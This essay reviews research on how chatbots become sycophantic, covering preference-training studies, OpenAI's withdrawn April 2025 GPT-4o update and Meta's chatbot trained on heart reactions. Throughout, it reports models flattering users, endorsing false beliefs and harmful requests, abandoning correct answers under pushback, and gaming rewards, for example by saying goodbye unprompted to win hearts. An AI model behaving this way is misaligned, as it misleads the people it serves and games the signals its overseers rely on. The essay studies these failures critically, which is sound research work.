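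Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a candid one can create this gap. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average, across these pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. If the average is positive, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and weak optimisation increases sycophancy. The average can be negative even when agreeing replies win more often. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 and the reward model scores candid replies slightly higher on average. The result assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they don't, it holds only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

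Raters might lean towards agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. The conjecture matters a great deal for chatbot companies because a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who asked.

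One study tested the link between reward and behaviour using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, keeping the best-scoring of N replies made sycophancy more common as N grew, while on the others it made sycophancy rarer. This may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results, since a reward model can score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on most.

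The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β·log(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative. In the table's example it is 0.2, which makes the two kinds of reply score the same. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But it needs a detector that can tell when a reply agrees and when the user is wrong, and training would push the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also leaves agreement at the original 30%, so it would not reduce sycophancy the model learned earlier.

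### Sycophancy before the preference stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the flattery was there before preference training. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, followed by a preference stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. For this stage, the three models use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

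The researchers ran three tests on each copy. The rebuttal test measured how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one on math and medical questions when given opposing arguments, which sometimes cited invented sources. In the opinion test, a user described their background and views and asked the model to choose between two positions. In the social test, people asked for advice, and an AI judge checked whether the reply validated them, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

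| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
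| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. In every row, the fine-tuned model's score before the preference stage was at least 92% of its score afterward. OLMo 3's biggest jump on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during the final reinforcement learning stage, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

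Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of flattery in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were fine-tuning datasets. This suggests at most that fine-tuning data contributed more, because a dataset can activate the direction without teaching the model the behaviour. The results also give some support to the idea that preference data causes flattery, since in all three models the preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones did.

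Tülu 3's 92% score on the opinion test overstates how much preference training contributes to flattery. A model with no lean towards the user would score 50%, and Tülu 3's base model already scored 72.1%. The score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of the preference stage, and the preference stage accounted for 7.2 of those points, or 36%.

A more serious problem is that the study hardly tests human preferences, so it can't show whether human raters cause flattery. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the developers of OLMo 3 simply labelled a large model's reply as better and a tiny model's reply as worse in nearly half of the preference pairs. GPT-4.1 chose the better reply in almost all the rest. A GPT model also judged Tülu 3's pairs.

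Human ratings may also have influenced the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizeable share of it consists of replies written by leading commercial chatbots, which had already been through preference training. If those chatbots learned to flatter from human ratings, a small model that imitates them would learn to flatter during fine-tuning. The researchers also scored one dataset of human preferences, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either kind of training data, but they describe this result as preliminary.

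### Two behaviours under one name

Other studies of the same models found a different origin. Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 a thousand multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the preference stage. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 points at that stage, but their rebuttals included made-up reasons and sources and were already overturning most correct answers before it. That left less room to detect a new tendency to drop correct answers for no reason.

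In the most informative experiment in this dispute, Blank and colleagues next trained OLMo 3 on only the pairs that set a large model's reply against a tiny one's, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%, even though the prompts and replies were identical. Hardly any of the pairs had anything to do with giving in. Only 4% of the full preference dataset involved more than one turn, and only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact. But the large model, when tested, was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the tiny one, and OLMo 3 somehow picked up this difference from replies that looked neutral. Across 15 more versions trained with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained version gave in.

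Optimising for preferences can greatly increase sycophancy even when nobody has said they like it. Training only to imitate the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase, which suggests that the contrast between better and worse replies was the main cause. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Human ratings could plausibly increase sycophancy in the same way, if raters choose a stronger model's replies for their clarity and the trained model also picks up the stronger model's other habits. But the effect depends on the data, since Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in during its own preference training.

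Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile many of these results. They ran 13 copies from five families of models and separated two quantities that a count of changed answers combines. The lead is how strongly the model favoured its own answer over the suggested one beforehand, in log-odds. The push is how far the user's claim moved those log-odds. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Training after the base stage increased every model's leads, so a chatbot can change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

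They found that deferring to a claim in the prompt and dropping an answer when the user objects emerge at different stages of training. Base models already defer to a claim that appears alongside the question, and they defer more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly strengthens these effects. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. This habit was already present after fine-tuning. The preference stage then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, it grew at each stage.

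When the user's objection named a different answer, the later copies switched to it 61–100% of the time. Several switched almost as often when their confidence in the original answer was high as when it was low, so the switching seems hard to explain as a response to evidence. Yao and colleagues tested only two-turn conversations with single-letter answers, so their results may not apply to long conversations about something like a marriage.

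In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put misleading cues into prompts, such as a suggested answer or a wrong worked example. Four of five base models changed their answers less than 4% as often as their chat versions did, which leaves some disagreement with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models defer to claims in the prompt. The fifth, Qwen 2.5, changed its answers more often than its chat version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues can't show that this is the reason, but sycophancy inherited this way would look as if it came from pretraining.

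### How biased are the raters?

Since none of those studies measured the human ratings, the most useful recent evidence on them comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction, because agreement is often correct. They used an AI grader to judge both whether the claim was valid and how far each reply went along with it. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of examples.

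They applied it to three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users choose between two models' replies, and Community Alignment collects the choices of annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Only the chosen reply agrees inappropriately | Only the other reply does |
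|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

People tended to choose the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points in the three datasets. But the margins were often large where agreement was warranted, such as when the user had a fact right. Where agreement was unwarranted, the results varied by dataset. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Raters in all three datasets also tended to avoid replies that wrongly contradicted the user, which is a good reason to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators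 like agreement.

These results weaken the case that human ratings cause flattery, but perhaps less than the small margins suggest. Most pairs provide no evidence about whether raters prefer inappropriate agreement, because both replies contain it or neither does. When exactly one reply contained it, raters chose that reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the worked example with β at 0.1, the same 55–45 split as in Chatbot Arena raised agreement from 30% to 76%. The comparison is rough because the inappropriate replies may have won for other reasons, such as better writing, which a real reward model would also learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but did not train a model on them, so they can't say how much this bias would affect one.

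The researchers did find two other ways sycophancy can arise, one of which is through AI judges. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with judges following such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value and 37.9% with a neutral judge. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

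Flattery can also increase without any training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before their question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, and a profile of somebody else had little effect. A company that saw flattery rise after adding a memory feature could easily mistake its ratings for the cause.

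### What would settle the question

Yang and colleagues contradict the claim that sycophancy arises mainly in the preference stage, at least for three small models. Their results are consistent with Sharma and colleagues, who said that earlier training probably contributed, and with Shapira and colleagues, who proved only what happens if the reward favours agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrow the older account by showing that raters' bias depends on who is rating and what the user has claimed. Human ratings aren't necessary for sycophancy. Whether they make it much worse in a chatbot trained heavily on its users' thumbs-ups is still unknown, because none of these studies compared a model trained on human ratings with the suspected bias to the same model trained on ratings without it.

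An experiment could test whether human ratings cause flattery by changing only the labels, as Blank and colleagues did. It would begin with a base model whose training text predates chatbots. One copy would learn to imitate replies written by people and another to imitate replies from commercial chatbots, which would show how much sycophancy a model inherits at that stage. Each copy would then write two replies to each of several thousand real questions, including many where the user is mistaken. Both replies should come from the same model. Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from different models, so its voters may be passing on a stronger model's habits along with their own preferences.

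An experiment could test whether human ratings cause flattery by comparing four sets of labels for the same pairs of replies. The person who asked the question would choose between the replies for the first set, a stranger for the second, and someone who knows the correct answer for the third. The fourth set would be random. The researchers would train models on each set at several values of β, then test them with prompts that contain a claim and with objections raised after the model answers. They would compare answers that the models gave with equal confidence.

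If the ratings cause sycophancy, the models trained on askers' choices should be more sycophantic than those trained on informed choices, and the difference should grow as β shrinks. A gap between askers and strangers would support the conjecture that people are worst at judging replies to their own questions. If sycophancy rose even with random labels, the optimisation itself would be the more likely cause. If the labels made little difference but the two starting copies stayed far apart, Yang and colleagues would be right to point to the earlier data. OpenAI and Meta could run most of this experiment more easily than a university, since they already collect ratings from the people who asked.

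## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of a chatbot becoming more flattering after its maker began rewarding thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case whether human ratings cause flattery. But the company published an unusually detailed account of how it had trained and approved the update, and reporters later spoke to many of its employees.

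### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The two reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article.

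Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects more examples from social media. One user claimed to have saved a toaster by diverting a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this wasn't wrong. When another user pointed out that the chatbot had become sycophantic, it complimented their self-awareness. A third pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, which ChatGPT wrote.

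Several of these users were trying to get bad responses from the model, so their screenshots show what it could produce but not how often it did. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, staff quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

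The update's behaviour broke OpenAI's own rules for its models, which the company publishes in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI had expanded the document to 63 pages in February 2025, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the relevant rule, under which the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back on requests that go against the user's best interests.

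### OpenAI's diagnosis

On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave a more detailed explanation on 2 May. To make an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't say what the main signal measured.

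The invented business plan from earlier shows how a new reward can outweigh an old one. A reward model fitted to thumbs ratings scored the flattering reply 0.77 higher than the candid one. If the main reward scores the candid reply 0.3 higher, β is 0.1, and the starting model gives both replies equally often, then the weight on the thumbs reward determines how often the trained model gives each reply.

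| Weight on the thumbs reward (main reward = 1) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 99% |

The model is candid more often than it flatters until the weight reaches about 0.39. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5, which a developer might consider a minor adjustment, would take the model from flattering a third of the time to flattering most of the time.

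Changes that look harmless separately can also add up. Suppose a model gives one flattering reply for every 20 candid ones (about 5% of replies), and three changes each triple those odds. Any one change alone would raise flattery to 13% of replies, which a company might miss or accept in return for other improvements. All three together would raise it to 57%.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no test that isolated the effect of the thumbs reward. OpenAI also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short profile of the user increases inappropriate agreement, which makes it plausible that memory also contributed.

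Later accounts haven't settled the matter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This conclusion is firmer than the one in OpenAI's own account, but the article doesn't describe a version trained without the thumbs reward either. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details.

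The thumbs reward may not have been the only cause. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version, which OpenAI restored and kept because it was better at maths, science and coding. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead says that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024.) Altman had also been getting puzzling emails since March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If OpenAI first used the thumbs reward in April, something else must have made the March version flattering.

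It is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. On 29 April OpenAI described them as a normal part of teaching its models how to behave, but on 2 May it described the reward based on them as an addition. These descriptions could both be true if the company had previously used the ratings in a way that affected its models less, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning, but OpenAI didn't explain this in either post.

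OpenAI was probably in a good position to find out how much the thumbs reward mattered. It tests changes separately before combining them, so it presumably had a version of GPT-4o with the thumbs reward and none of the other changes. It could have run a sycophancy test on that version and on the full update with only the thumbs reward removed.

### How the update passed review

On 2 May, OpenAI described the checks that a new version of ChatGPT had to pass. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users try the model in an A/B test.

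The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B tests also looked good. According to the Times, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

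HH did worse in the vibe check. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI had been warned about the problem before it launched the model.

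OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from the users who had tried it. User approval therefore influenced the result twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. The A/B test also helped pick HH from several candidates. Choosing the most popular version is itself a form of optimisation, and any taste for flattery among users would have distorted that choice in the same direction as the reward. The company overruled its staff's judgement, which was the only check on the model's manner that didn't depend on user approval.

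It is less obvious why users liked HH in the test but complained about it a few days later. These may have been different people, since the A/B test averaged over all participants, while the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. People may also enjoy compliments in a private chat but find them embarrassing in a collection of screenshots. The outcry therefore doesn't prove that the average user wanted the update withdrawn. Public complaints are also an unreliable way to catch flattery, because people share it when it is absurd and might never have mocked a model that praised weak business plans a little too warmly.

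### Should thumbs ratings be a reward at all?

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. In its first statement, it had promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise at either point to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

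Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was risky to train models on thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, argued that the reward should never come from users. He thought it mattered little if a model learned to cheat on maths problems, since this would only produce some wrong answers, but that a model learning to cheat on user metrics was learning to manipulate people.

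OpenAI argues that the ratings are worth keeping because they are often useful, particularly the thumbs-downs. The company builds its models for users, so it considers their feedback critical and sees its job as interpreting that feedback correctly. On this view, OpenAI's mistake in April was to trust the numbers over its testers.

Shear is right that gaming a person's approval is worse than gaming a maths test, but his rule would not remove the problem. A model could also game the approval of paid annotators. Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers, too, became worse at rejecting persuasive errors as the questions got harder. A company that ignored its users would also miss their complaints. A company could instead reward only the absence of complaints, but users sometimes give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, so the model could still learn to agree with them. It is probably safer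 to use ratings to find conversations that went badly and have somebody else work out a good reply, although this costs much more than counting clicks.

### Return visits

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, posted on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". But it also tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it said showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

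Return visits are a better measure than time spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can get longer while becoming less valuable to the user, whereas coming back requires a decision. But by the employees' account, users were more likely to return daily to HH, the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so the measure OpenAI defended in August had been higher for that model. Monthly returns might be more informative if people tire of flattery, though loneliness and habit would still inflate them.

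The company also had commercial reasons to watch this number. In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which he says was controversial among researchers at the time. In October 2025 he told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and declared a "Code Orange". The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal isn't a training reward, and OpenAI could meet it by making ChatGPT more useful, but it gives staff a reason to approve a version like HH the next time one does well in an A/B test.

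Such a company can be slow to adopt features that reduce use. In its August post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Safety researchers had proposed this after a study of heavy users conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

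### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The late-March version stayed in use after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. An update that lasted about four days can't account for all of these cases, and case reports can't establish how often the chatbot's validation caused a crisis or worsened an existing one. But the cases are a reason to care about flattery too mild to attract public ridicule.

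In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. The director of the Stanford lab said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. When Turley declared the Code Orange, he said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI began letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly.

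In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fans had already saved the model once, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting again, partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. That would be about 800,000 people if OpenAI was counting from the 800 million weekly users that the Times had reported a few months earlier.

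Their loyalty is evidence against the view that people like flattery only in the moment. These users had used GPT-4o for months, so their opinion is closer to later satisfaction than a thumbs-up is. But they weren't defending HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before. They were also the people who had liked GPT-4o most, since anyone who got bad advice or grew tired of the praise had probably stopped using it. And users who depend on a chatbot may fight to keep it whether or not it is good for them. The protests show that some approval lasts, but not that most users would have endorsed the model on reflection.

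Letting users choose a personality seems a sensible response, since those who want warmth can have it without imposing it on everyone else. But a friendly chatbot can still endorse a bad plan, so OpenAI has to train each personality to be honest, and users' ratings may not help much with that.

### OpenAI's rules and tests in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the default behaviours of the company's models. Users and developers can override defaults within safety limits, so someone who wants uncritical encouragement should be able to ask for it. Providing it on request is much easier to defend than flattering people who never asked. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves the company to decide which time on the site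 is good for people.

OpenAI now has the kind of test it lacked in April 2025. It has released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that tests as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each, and says it assesses truthfulness and sycophancy separately in more depth. Its models have followed the rules better over time, although OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The company deliberately leaves training recipes out of the Model Spec, so readers can't tell from it how much weight thumbs ratings carry today.

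OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a test of emotional reliance. Simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model, and the score is the share of its messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing long conversations is sensible because OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in them. But Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, had criticised the mental health tests for an earlier model because they only checked whether replies broke a policy. Astra's score also measures policy compliance, so it doesn't show whether the replies helped the user.

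The same report describes a more careful way to use feedback. OpenAI takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then checks whether the new model repeats that error or makes any others. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the flagged errors. OpenAI uses the complaints to choose which conversations to test, but scores the model on whether its answers are correct rather than on whether users like them.

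Reducing the role of users' approval doesn't end reward hacking, because other graders have weaknesses too. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritise this in upcoming releases. The company will need some way to measure this, but in April 2025 both side-by-side preferences and daily return visits favoured HH.

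## Meta's chatbots: training on heart reactions and engagement

OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave thumbs ratings in its April 2025 update. Meta has been more open about two systems, publishing reward weights, live test results and one clear failure. One system is Meta AI, a general assistant that Han and colleagues trained to attract heart reactions, in work released in May 2025. The other is the set of AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues described how Meta developed 15 successive versions of these characters to increase engagement.

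### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, mostly when they are bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. They often use the heart to sign off. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. Meta has so many users that even 0.1% of replies provided enough hearts to train on.

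To check whether reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers measured retention, counting users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They controlled for the number of messages and image requests each user sent on that first day. The odds of retention were 8% higher for every additional ten percentage points of a user's first-day replies that received a heart, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up, so the researchers chose hearts.

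An 8% increase in the odds is small. If 30% of users normally came back, it would raise that to 31.6%. It is also a correlation across users, so it doesn't show that changing the chatbot to attract more hearts would make anyone come back. Someone who uses Meta AI for company may give more hearts and also return more often, whichever version they talk to.

Even if the whole correlation were causal, training could hardly have affected retention by increasing hearts. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the most successful version raised that rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. By the regression's estimate, this would increase the odds of retention by about 0.02%, or roughly five more retained users in every 100,000. Meta had randomly assigned users to different versions, so it could have measured the effect on retention directly, but the researchers report only the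 effect on hearts and leave retention and trust to future work.

### Teaching a model to predict hearts

The researchers trained the reward model on a million logged replies. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether it received a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

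That accuracy may partly come from recognising conversations that tend to attract hearts, the weakness of single clicks described earlier. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single replies instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to the raters' choice. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on pairs. This is encouraging, but the test removed the main difficulty with real hearts, which is that a reward model can often predict the label from the conversation alone. In the test it couldn't, because every conversation was equally likely to supply a good or a bad reply.

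The reward model was very good at predicting the average number of hearts a new chatbot would get. Across ten versions that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live tests. The researchers suggest using it to block releases that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. However, this could block a chatbot just for being franker with its users. The reward model also scored justified refusals too low, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped.

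### The three-way test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both learned from paid annotators. Only the weight on hearts varied. Users then talked to one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
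|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million replies, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much larger than chance would explain. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The calculation treats every message as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can give many hearts. Allowing for this would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

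The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. But the helpfulness reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the gap between two replies' scores can be converted into the probability that annotators would prefer one to the other. If the average gap is typical, they would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56%. The aggressive version's loss is large enough to matter, but most people would struggle to notice it in a single conversation.

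### Why the chatbot said goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said "bye" every time. In another example, a user greeted a heart-trained chatbot, and it answered that it had been nice chatting.

The training data explain this behaviour. People often give a heart as they leave, when the chatbot is likely to be saying goodbye too, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Both the heart and the goodbye came from a pleasant conversation ending. A chatbot in training can't change how pleasant the conversation has been, but it can say goodbye, and the reward model scored replies higher when it did. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question invites the user to type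 an answer instead of leaving a heart.

The moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, though Han and colleagues say they saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. Their claim is true if reward hacking means saying goodbye over and over. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This should remove goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, provided the helpfulness model gives those replies low scores.

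The goodbyes also explain little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2% more of its replies than the baseline. If each of those replies was twice as likely to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. Farewells without the word "bye" might add a little more. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, and the researchers think it was tone. Replies were about as long as before but more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

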